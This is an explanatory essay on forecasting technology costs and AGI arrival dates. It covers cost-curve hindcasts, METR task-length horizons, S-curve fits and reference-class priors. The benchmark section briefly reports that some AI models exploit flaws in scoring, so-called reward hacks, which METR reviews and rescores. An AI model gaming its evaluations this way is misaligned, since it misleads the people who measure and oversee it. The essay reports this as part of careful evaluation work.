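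The formulas did better than the experts. Each forecast included a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost, and the formulas' ranges contained it much more often. Their middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six, costs had fallen further by 2019 than either the formulas or the experts had suggested. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, including widespread government support. If so, the six results are not really independent, because the same policies could have affected them all.

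The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead. The researchers warned against concluding that formulas beat experts in most cases, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The study gives the minister a modest reason to prefer the economist's procedure where a long cost record exists.

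Battery experts' forecasts were even less accurate. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) describes 1,100 expert forecasts whose average price curve reached about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends Wright's law instead because it fits past battery prices almost perfectly. But a close fit is weaker evidence than a hindcast, and Nordhaus's formula also fitted the past well.

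Trend extrapolation would have missed some surprises too. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimated that, over five recent years, the cost of onshore wind power fell two to four times as much per doubling of capacity as it had historically. Experts surveyed in 2015 did not foresee this faster decline.

Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then used the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper to estimate cost ranges. For wind and two kinds of solar power, these ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. This method could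 help with technologies too new to have a cost trend of their own.

### When trends change

Rocket launch costs show how badly an extrapolation can fail. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) gathers costs for 4,405 launches. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s, then stayed roughly level until the early 1990s. An analyst in 1972 who assumed that the cost would keep falling at the same percentage rate for twenty years would have forecast less than $2,000, under a tenth of the actual cost.

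More recently, Terzi and Nicoli fitted Wright's law to launches up to 2015 and used it to forecast costs up to 2025. Unlike earlier forecasts, theirs generally underestimated how far costs would fall, though their most accurate version stayed within its margin of error until 2023. The amount sent into orbit annually grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020. Wright's law cannot predict such a surge because the forecaster has to supply the production figures.

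A steady trend can also hide parts that change at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind turbines from the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs have not fallen. If each part makes up half the total, the total falls by 2% in the first year. Extending that rate for thirty years gives 55% of the original cost, but forecasting the two parts separately gives 65%, and the gap keeps growing. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect solar power to reach about $8 by 2050, because panel costs and other building costs have each fallen by about 12% a year.

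Splitting up a trend gives the analyst more choices. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Different reasonable assumptions about how savings spread between regions and types of machine led to very different cost projections, even with the same rate of learning.

Solar power may eventually provide a test between Moore's law and Wright's. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their present rates, so their growth has to slow. If costs depend on time alone, as in Moore's law, the forecast of $8 stands. If they depend on production, as in Wright's law, solar power will still cost $12–15 in 2050. An analyst who extends any trend that has depended on rapidly growing production or investment faces the same question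 of whether the trend will hold when that growth slows.

### Which technologies the tests include

Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data in a constant unit. This excluded any product that companies abandoned after a few years. The results therefore apply to technologies that lasted, but a forecaster working early in a technology's life does not know whether it will last.

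Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They chose which to drop by looking at the complete records, which forecasters would not have had at the time. Early forecasters could easily have expected nuclear power to become cheap. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Extrapolation might have done better than the experts because its cost was rising, but the hindcast did not include nuclear power.

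When Farmer and Lafond removed half of their 53 technologies at random, the pattern of errors hardly changed, so a few unusual products did not produce the result. But random removal cannot correct a bias that all the products share. Nearly three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals, a category that includes metals, and many of their records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a single book published in 1972. The 53 technologies therefore cover far fewer than 53 separate fields.

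Farmer and Lafond expected better measurements to make their forecasts more accurate, because some of the products they studied improved in ways that the price did not capture. A television set, for example, counted as the same unit even as its quality rose dramatically. Better measurements may improve forecasts for products that lasted, but they do not help anyone estimate how accurate extrapolation is for products that failed.

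### From a lower cost to a new ability

All these tests concern the cost of things people could already make. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that performance also tends to improve exponentially, at a different rate for each technology. Even with a perfect forecast of performance, a forecaster can predict when a new ability will arrive only if they know what level of performance it requires.

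Sometimes that level is known. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar panels would need about 11 years to undercut a hypothetical competitor that started at a third of their price and never got cheaper. The level was clear because both prices were in dollars. It was also clear in chess, where one rating system covers people and programs. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues recount in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

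For many new abilities, nobody knows what level a trend must reach before the ability appears. Two analysts may agree about the trend but disagree by a factor of ten about the level needed. Their forecast dates will then be just over three years apart if the quantity doubles every year, and about 24 years apart if it grows by 10% a year. Hindcasts of prices do not measure this source of error, because they compare a forecast price with an actual price.

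*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* forecast breakthrough technologies poorly. The paper suggests tracking improvements in components such as computer chips and lasers to see when new products become economically feasible. This could work for a product that engineers know how to build but can't yet build cheaply. It would help much less if nobody knows how to build the product or whether better components would be enough.

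### Moore's law as a plan

Moore's law is the most famous success of trend extrapolation, but it may have come true partly because the chip industry used it for planning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association included it in a formal technology roadmap. A company that expects its rivals to be ready for the next doubling has a strong reason to be ready too.

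Planning cannot fully explain the trend, because it was regular enough to impress the industry before it became part of the roadmap. Costs have also fallen roughly exponentially in other industries, including basic chemicals. It is unclear how much longer or more smoothly the chip trend ran because of the roadmap, since there is no history of chips without the roadmap to compare it with.

The economist should therefore be careful about citing Moore's law as evidence that trends continue by themselves, because companies spent heavily to keep it going. A trend that depends on such spending can stop when the spending ends. For example, the cost of reaching orbit stopped falling once the Apollo programme ended and its Saturn V rocket went out of use.

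## Do trends in AI progress continue well enough to extrapolate?

An extrapolated date for AGI depends on a chain of steps. Money buys computing power, which helps companies build models that perform better on some measure, such as test scores or the length of task a model can complete. Forecasters then assume that good enough performance means AI can do most valuable work. Each step can fail separately. Spending could stop, as it did when Apollo ended, scores could level off while spending grows, or scores could keep rising without AI becoming much more useful.

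### From computing power to performance

Researchers have tested the first step by predicting training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of a series of small models and extend it to a larger one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasting that carry predictive information. But a minister can't tell from a predicted loss which jobs a model will be able to do.

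Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are closer to what the minister wants to know. The trouble is that each covers a narrow range. Early models all score zero on a very hard test, and recent ones all do nearly perfectly on an easy one, so no single benchmark reveals a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The work came from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and it assumes that

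score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and *σ* is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three families of Llama models, with the same algorithms and data used throughout each family. On average, ten times the computing power added about 0.39 units. Equal gains therefore require ever larger increases in spending, unless chips get cheaper or algorithms improve.

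Ho and colleagues estimate that improvements in algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even if computing power stayed constant, while the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year in total. So if computing power stopped growing, progress might continue at a little over half its recent pace. This figure is rough, since the estimates for algorithms range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. It may also be too high, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

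### How METR measures task length

Units of AI capability are hard to relate to work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and that METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Each AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

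*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. METR also reports 80% horizons, which were about a fifth as long in the 2025 paper. At that ratio, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

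The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI system can work alone. The systems usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

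Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### Which years should the line include?

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, but the doubling time in later years was much shorter. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to go from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work.

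| Years included | Doubling time | Time from one-hour to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 48 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 32 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 22 months |

The step takes about 7.4 doublings. Forecasters often round the doubling time to seven months or four months, which would make the step take about 52 months or 30 months. Two analysts who use the same data and both assume exponential growth could therefore disagree by almost two years.

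A longer window of data makes the slope more certain, but it describes current conditions less well because it includes years when companies built models differently. As with technology costs, a mistake in the slope adds to the forecast's error every year, so a slope fitted to two years of data is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast. The economist would need a rule for choosing the window, preferably one that had worked on earlier AI data, and METR's estimates don't include one.

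The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time from 2024 onwards was 109 days on METR's old task set and 89 days on its new one. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that pace continued, models would be able to finish month-long tasks about seven months later.

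### How reliable are the horizons?

The slope of METR's trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, this would shift the date for reaching a given task length by about five months.

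ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster and make the tasks look shorter than they are. This would bias the slope. METR also had few human times for the long tasks that matter most to the forecast. In the January 2026 set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' time horizons passed through this easier range between about 2023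 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress in those years. This can't explain the continued fast growth afterwards, because the relation was close to METR's straight line above 30 minutes.

### Did the trends predict later models?

Ho and colleagues tested their capability trend with a hindcast. Using only models released before September 2024, they extended the trend line over the following year and found that actual progress was slightly faster. They deliberately chose a difficult starting point, just before companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The line came close despite this large change in method, which is encouraging. However, this was a single hindcast over one year, whereas Farmer and Lafond scored thousands of forecasts of technology costs.

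The miss was part of a broader speed-up. Ho and colleagues found a change of slope in the full record in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Their method is prone to false alarms, and in simulated data with no acceleration it detected one 38% of the time on average. But METR's task lengths, a different kind of measurement, also suggested a speed-up in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

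Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace between the old and new rates, which proved too slow because progress stayed on the faster trend. At first, Todd also failed to see that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

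A forecast made in January 2026 had a similar result. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate alone is weak evidence, but Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The work week that The Information reported in November is about 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

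Ignoring the trend has sometimes led people to expect too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 because companies were using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Early in 2026 another post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

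These cases resemble the "broken leg" problem, because each forecaster had a sensible reason to think the recent pace would change, and it mostly continued. But only extending the trend since 2024 worked. People who extended the trend since 2019 predicted slower progress than occurred. An analyst who now picks the shorter window because it did best is choosing a method after seeing the results.

AI progress may already have accelerated again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in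 October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public task-length data don't show an obvious second speed-up, since the doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than those METR had already measured from 2024 onwards.

### The S-curve alternative

An exponential trend can also be the early part of an S-curve, which rises ever faster until an inflection point and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

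The two teams fitted their curves differently. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives recent models nearly all the influence. In METR's original data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. A 10% error in the newer model's horizon adds more squared error than an estimate three times too high for the older model. Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR had not fitted its curve to minimise that measure.

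Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve. In that model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They proved that the product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. On this view, rapid growth continues only if researchers keep making breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

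All these tests were in-sample, meaning that Ge and colleagues judged each curve by the same data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge this and note that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile and did not present their own curve as a rigorous forecast.

METR says it rejected a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. When the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a ceiling.

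Later AI models went well past the ceiling of the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, and the best models released around that point, in June 2025, had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in December 2025, though with a very wide interval. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling. The second forecasting model held up longer because its forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, when they flattened. Four months later, METR's update found that growth on checkable tasks was still exponential.

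So the exponential did better in the first test on new data. Growth could still plateau later, and it is unclear what would prevent that. Norton would ask for a fact about AI that makes continued growth likely, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart does not provide one.

### When a benchmark stops measuring

Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. METR's tasks had the same problem, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its existing set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The upper end of its interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end, a difference equal to over a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. Adding harder tasks makes measurement possible again, but the trend then combines results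 from different tests.

Ho and colleagues' combined scale partly solves this by linking old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both. It is less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores contain little information about a benchmark's difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

Scores can also rise because companies train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR chose its original tasks so that a program could check the results. Models may therefore improve faster on such tasks than on other work, even if no company trains on the test itself. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence that companies specialise. Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability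 on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

Some models earn credit by exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR checks its results for these "reward hacks", and human reviewers decide which runs to rescore. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored.

### From scores to useful work

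METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do a professional's day of work. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers, whereas employees know their projects and colleagues. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and later METR work found that they succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length.

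The November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A few grades like these can show improvement, but they don't provide a growth rate that an analyst could extrapolate.

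Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, not even the two that led Epoch's capability index, met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing benchmark-based horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would make 80% success much harder to reach.

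A constant 33-fold gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work would delay useful abilities but not prevent them. The delay would be about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the delay will keep growing, and an analyst will need a separate trend for real work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that trend.

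### Which links have a record in AI?

Forecasters now have some direct evidence that performance on well-specified, checkable tasks keeps growing exponentially for a year or two. Scaling laws have also predicted training loss. The evidence on task performance is less varied than it might seem from the number of forecasts, because most of them cover the same companies, models and period of rapid growth.

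For longer forecasts, the economist still has to rely on evidence from other technologies. Chips and solar panels kept improving for decades, but this supports an AI forecast only if companies can keep expanding computing power and finding better algorithms. Those records mostly track prices, so they offer little help in predicting useful work from benchmark scores.

The economist's date of 2036 depends heavily on that untested step. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of one work week in late 2026 would grow to nearly 3,000 years of one person's work by late 2036. Few people would require a horizon that long for AGI. To get from METR's trend to 2036, the economist must therefore assume either that growth will slow sharply or that AI with very long horizons on METR's tasks will still be unable to do most jobs, and the trend's record so far supports neither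 assumption.

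## Can comparison with similar past cases support AI forecasts?

A forecaster who uses a trend in AI performance to predict when AGI will arrive has to decide what level of performance counts as AGI. Comparison with past cases avoids this step. The forecaster finds out how long other ambitious technologies took to arrive, or how often similar projects succeeded, and starts from that figure without a theory of how AI will improve.

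### How reference-class forecasting works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a careful version of this method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency. They observed that people planning a project tend to think about its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. Scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their work will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. One reason is that a plan can go wrong in many ways. Each possible delay seems unlikely to the planner, but the chance of at least one can be high.

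The remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take. Forecasters now call this the "outside view", and call reasoning from the details of the case the "inside view". Kahneman and Tversky combined the two in five steps, which they illustrated with the sales of a new book:

1. Choose a reference class with known outcomes, such as other books of the same type.
2. Find the distribution of those outcomes. Here, the average book sells 4,000 copies.
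3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such guesses predict outcomes. The publisher expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Since guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, this gives a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 1.
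5. Move the estimate towards the class average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If the publisher's guesses were no better than chance, the forecast would be 4,000. Most people skip the last two steps and predict exceptional sales for a manuscript that impressed them exceptionally, even when they know that impressions predict sales poorly.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between size and similarity. For a new hardback novel, the class of all hardback novels is large but very mixed, while the author's earlier books are more similar but may number only three. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that it sometimes helps to change the quantity being forecast. The costs of a new aircraft and a new drug are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget are easier to compare because they depend on how realistic planners are.

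Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia, had little or no relevant data from similar past cases. They wrote that forecasters of such events have to rely on the details of the case. The arrival of AGI looks very much like their leukaemia example.

They also accepted that the method will hardly ever predict an outcome outside the range of past cases, but argued that anyone who tries to spot the exceptions will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions. That is a good reason for a publisher with hundreds of books not to try, since missing a few bestsellers would do it little harm. But the minister has only one case to judge, and AGI could well be exceptional.

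### Tests on projects and world events

In 1977 nobody had systematically tested the procedure. Much of the later evidence comes from large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

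Bent Flyvbjerg later helped turn such records into guidance for Britain's Department for Transport. Railway planners were to add 40% to their cost estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. A railway estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £157 million to have that 80% chance. These figures are strong evidence that ordinary estimates were too low, but weaker evidence that the corrected estimates are accurate, because the corrections came from projects that had already finished.

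*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) offers a more direct comparison, using data from real projects to test reference-class forecasting against two common alternatives. One simulates many possible courses of a project, and the other estimates its final cost and duration from progress and spending so far. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

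World events are less alike than railways. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. Some participants received less than an hour of training in several techniques, including looking for comparison cases. Their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained participants. A score of 0.20, for example, would improve to between about 0.18 and 0.19. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from comparison, because the training also covered other techniques. Participants who mentioned comparison cases in their written reasons also tended to be more accurate, but they may have been more careful in other ways.

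The method has succeeded most clearly where many cases are finished, their outcomes are on record, and forecasters roughly agree on which cases belong together. A railway planner can look up what dozens of completed railways cost, whereas someone forecasting AGI has no completed cases and has to decide what kind of event AGI is.

### Counting the years without AGI

Forecasters can count past failures when there are no successes to count. Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and no one has built AGI in any year since. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for records like this and applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each period as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and it starts from the assumption that every possible value of that chance is equally likely.

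In practice, this means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is:

*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1)

Seventy years passed between 1956 and 2026, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But the answer depends on the starting year.

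| Count from | Reason for starting then | Failed years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 27% |
| 2012 | Neural networks made a breakthrough in recognising images | 14 | 40% |

All these starting years are defensible, and Laplace's rule provides no way to choose between them. Researchers were already aiming for AGI in 1956, which is a reason to count their failures. But they had so little computing power that their failures may be almost no evidence about the chances of today's researchers, which is a reason to start in 2012.

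Oddly, the rule also implies that the wait for a 50% chance of AGI is always one year longer than the time people have already spent trying to build it. If they started in 1956, the 50% date is 2097, and if they started in 2012, it is 2041. The minister could reasonably object that these dates contain very little information about AI.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) improved this calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. A prior is a probability that someone holds before considering particular evidence. Davidson asked what a person should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only a yearly note on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived.

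Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about the early years of AI research. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Nobody who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would have accepted these odds. A forecast that starts out this optimistic will still be somewhat too optimistic after 70 failures.

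Davidson therefore replaced the first-year chance of one half with a much smaller number, 1/*N*. In the simplest version, the chance of AGI within *k* years after *n* failures becomes:

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. At the end of 2026, the formula gives these chances of AGI within ten years:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
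|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the assumed chance of success in the first year is small, the choice of starting year hardly affects the forecast, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. But the forecast then depends heavily on that first-year chance, so forecasters disagree about it instead of the starting year.

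Davidson used reference classes to choose that number, and considered the most relevant one to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so it would omit a technology that researchers pursued for 200 years without result. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031, close to the engineer's date, but ignores such failures. To allow for them, Davidson's cautious estimate gave a project in this class only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300.

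Davidson used other classes to set upper limits on the chance of AGI. He counted perhaps two past technologies that had transformed work and society as much as AGI might. AGI cannot be more likely than a transformation of that size from any technology, which suggested a first-year chance below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were also trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and it would be surprising if several of them arrived within a decade, which suggested a limit of 1/100. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class had the best data but was the least similar to AGI.

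Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best guess. With trials counted from 1956, the best guess gave a 4% chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036. Two other versions counted effort instead of years. In one, each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers was a trial, which raised the estimate to 8%. In the other, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, and the estimate was 15%. Davidson gave each version a weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% overall. Other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

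One of Davidson's assumptions for the version based on computing power is already out of date. He conservatively assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In this version, faster spending means more trials each year and a higher chance of early success, but also more failures to learn from if AGI does not come.

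Davidson called all the arguments from reference classes fairly weak and the final weights a matter of intuition. A larger limitation is that the calculation deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, AI systems could finish some software tasks that take people a week, so the same omission might now make the probabilities too low. The economist could start from 8%, but how far to move from it would depend mostly on the trends that the calculation leaves out.

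### Which past events does AI resemble?

The economist Robin Hanson chose a very different class in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), comparing the possible arrival of intelligent machines with the two great accelerations in human history. Hanson estimated that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. A third acceleration as large as these would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's class contains only two events, so it gives almost no idea of how much such accelerations vary.

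Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to this style of argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), an essay that mainly criticized people for using a comparison to end a discussion. He accepted that students should estimate when they will finish an assignment from when they finished earlier ones, because the same causes are at work each time. But he argued that when two people disagree about whether AI is like farming, neither can settle the matter by announcing a reference class, because they disagree about whether the cases are similar. Norton's demand for a shared fact leads to much the same conclusion. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, agreed with Yudkowsky that discussion should continue after someone proposes a reference class.

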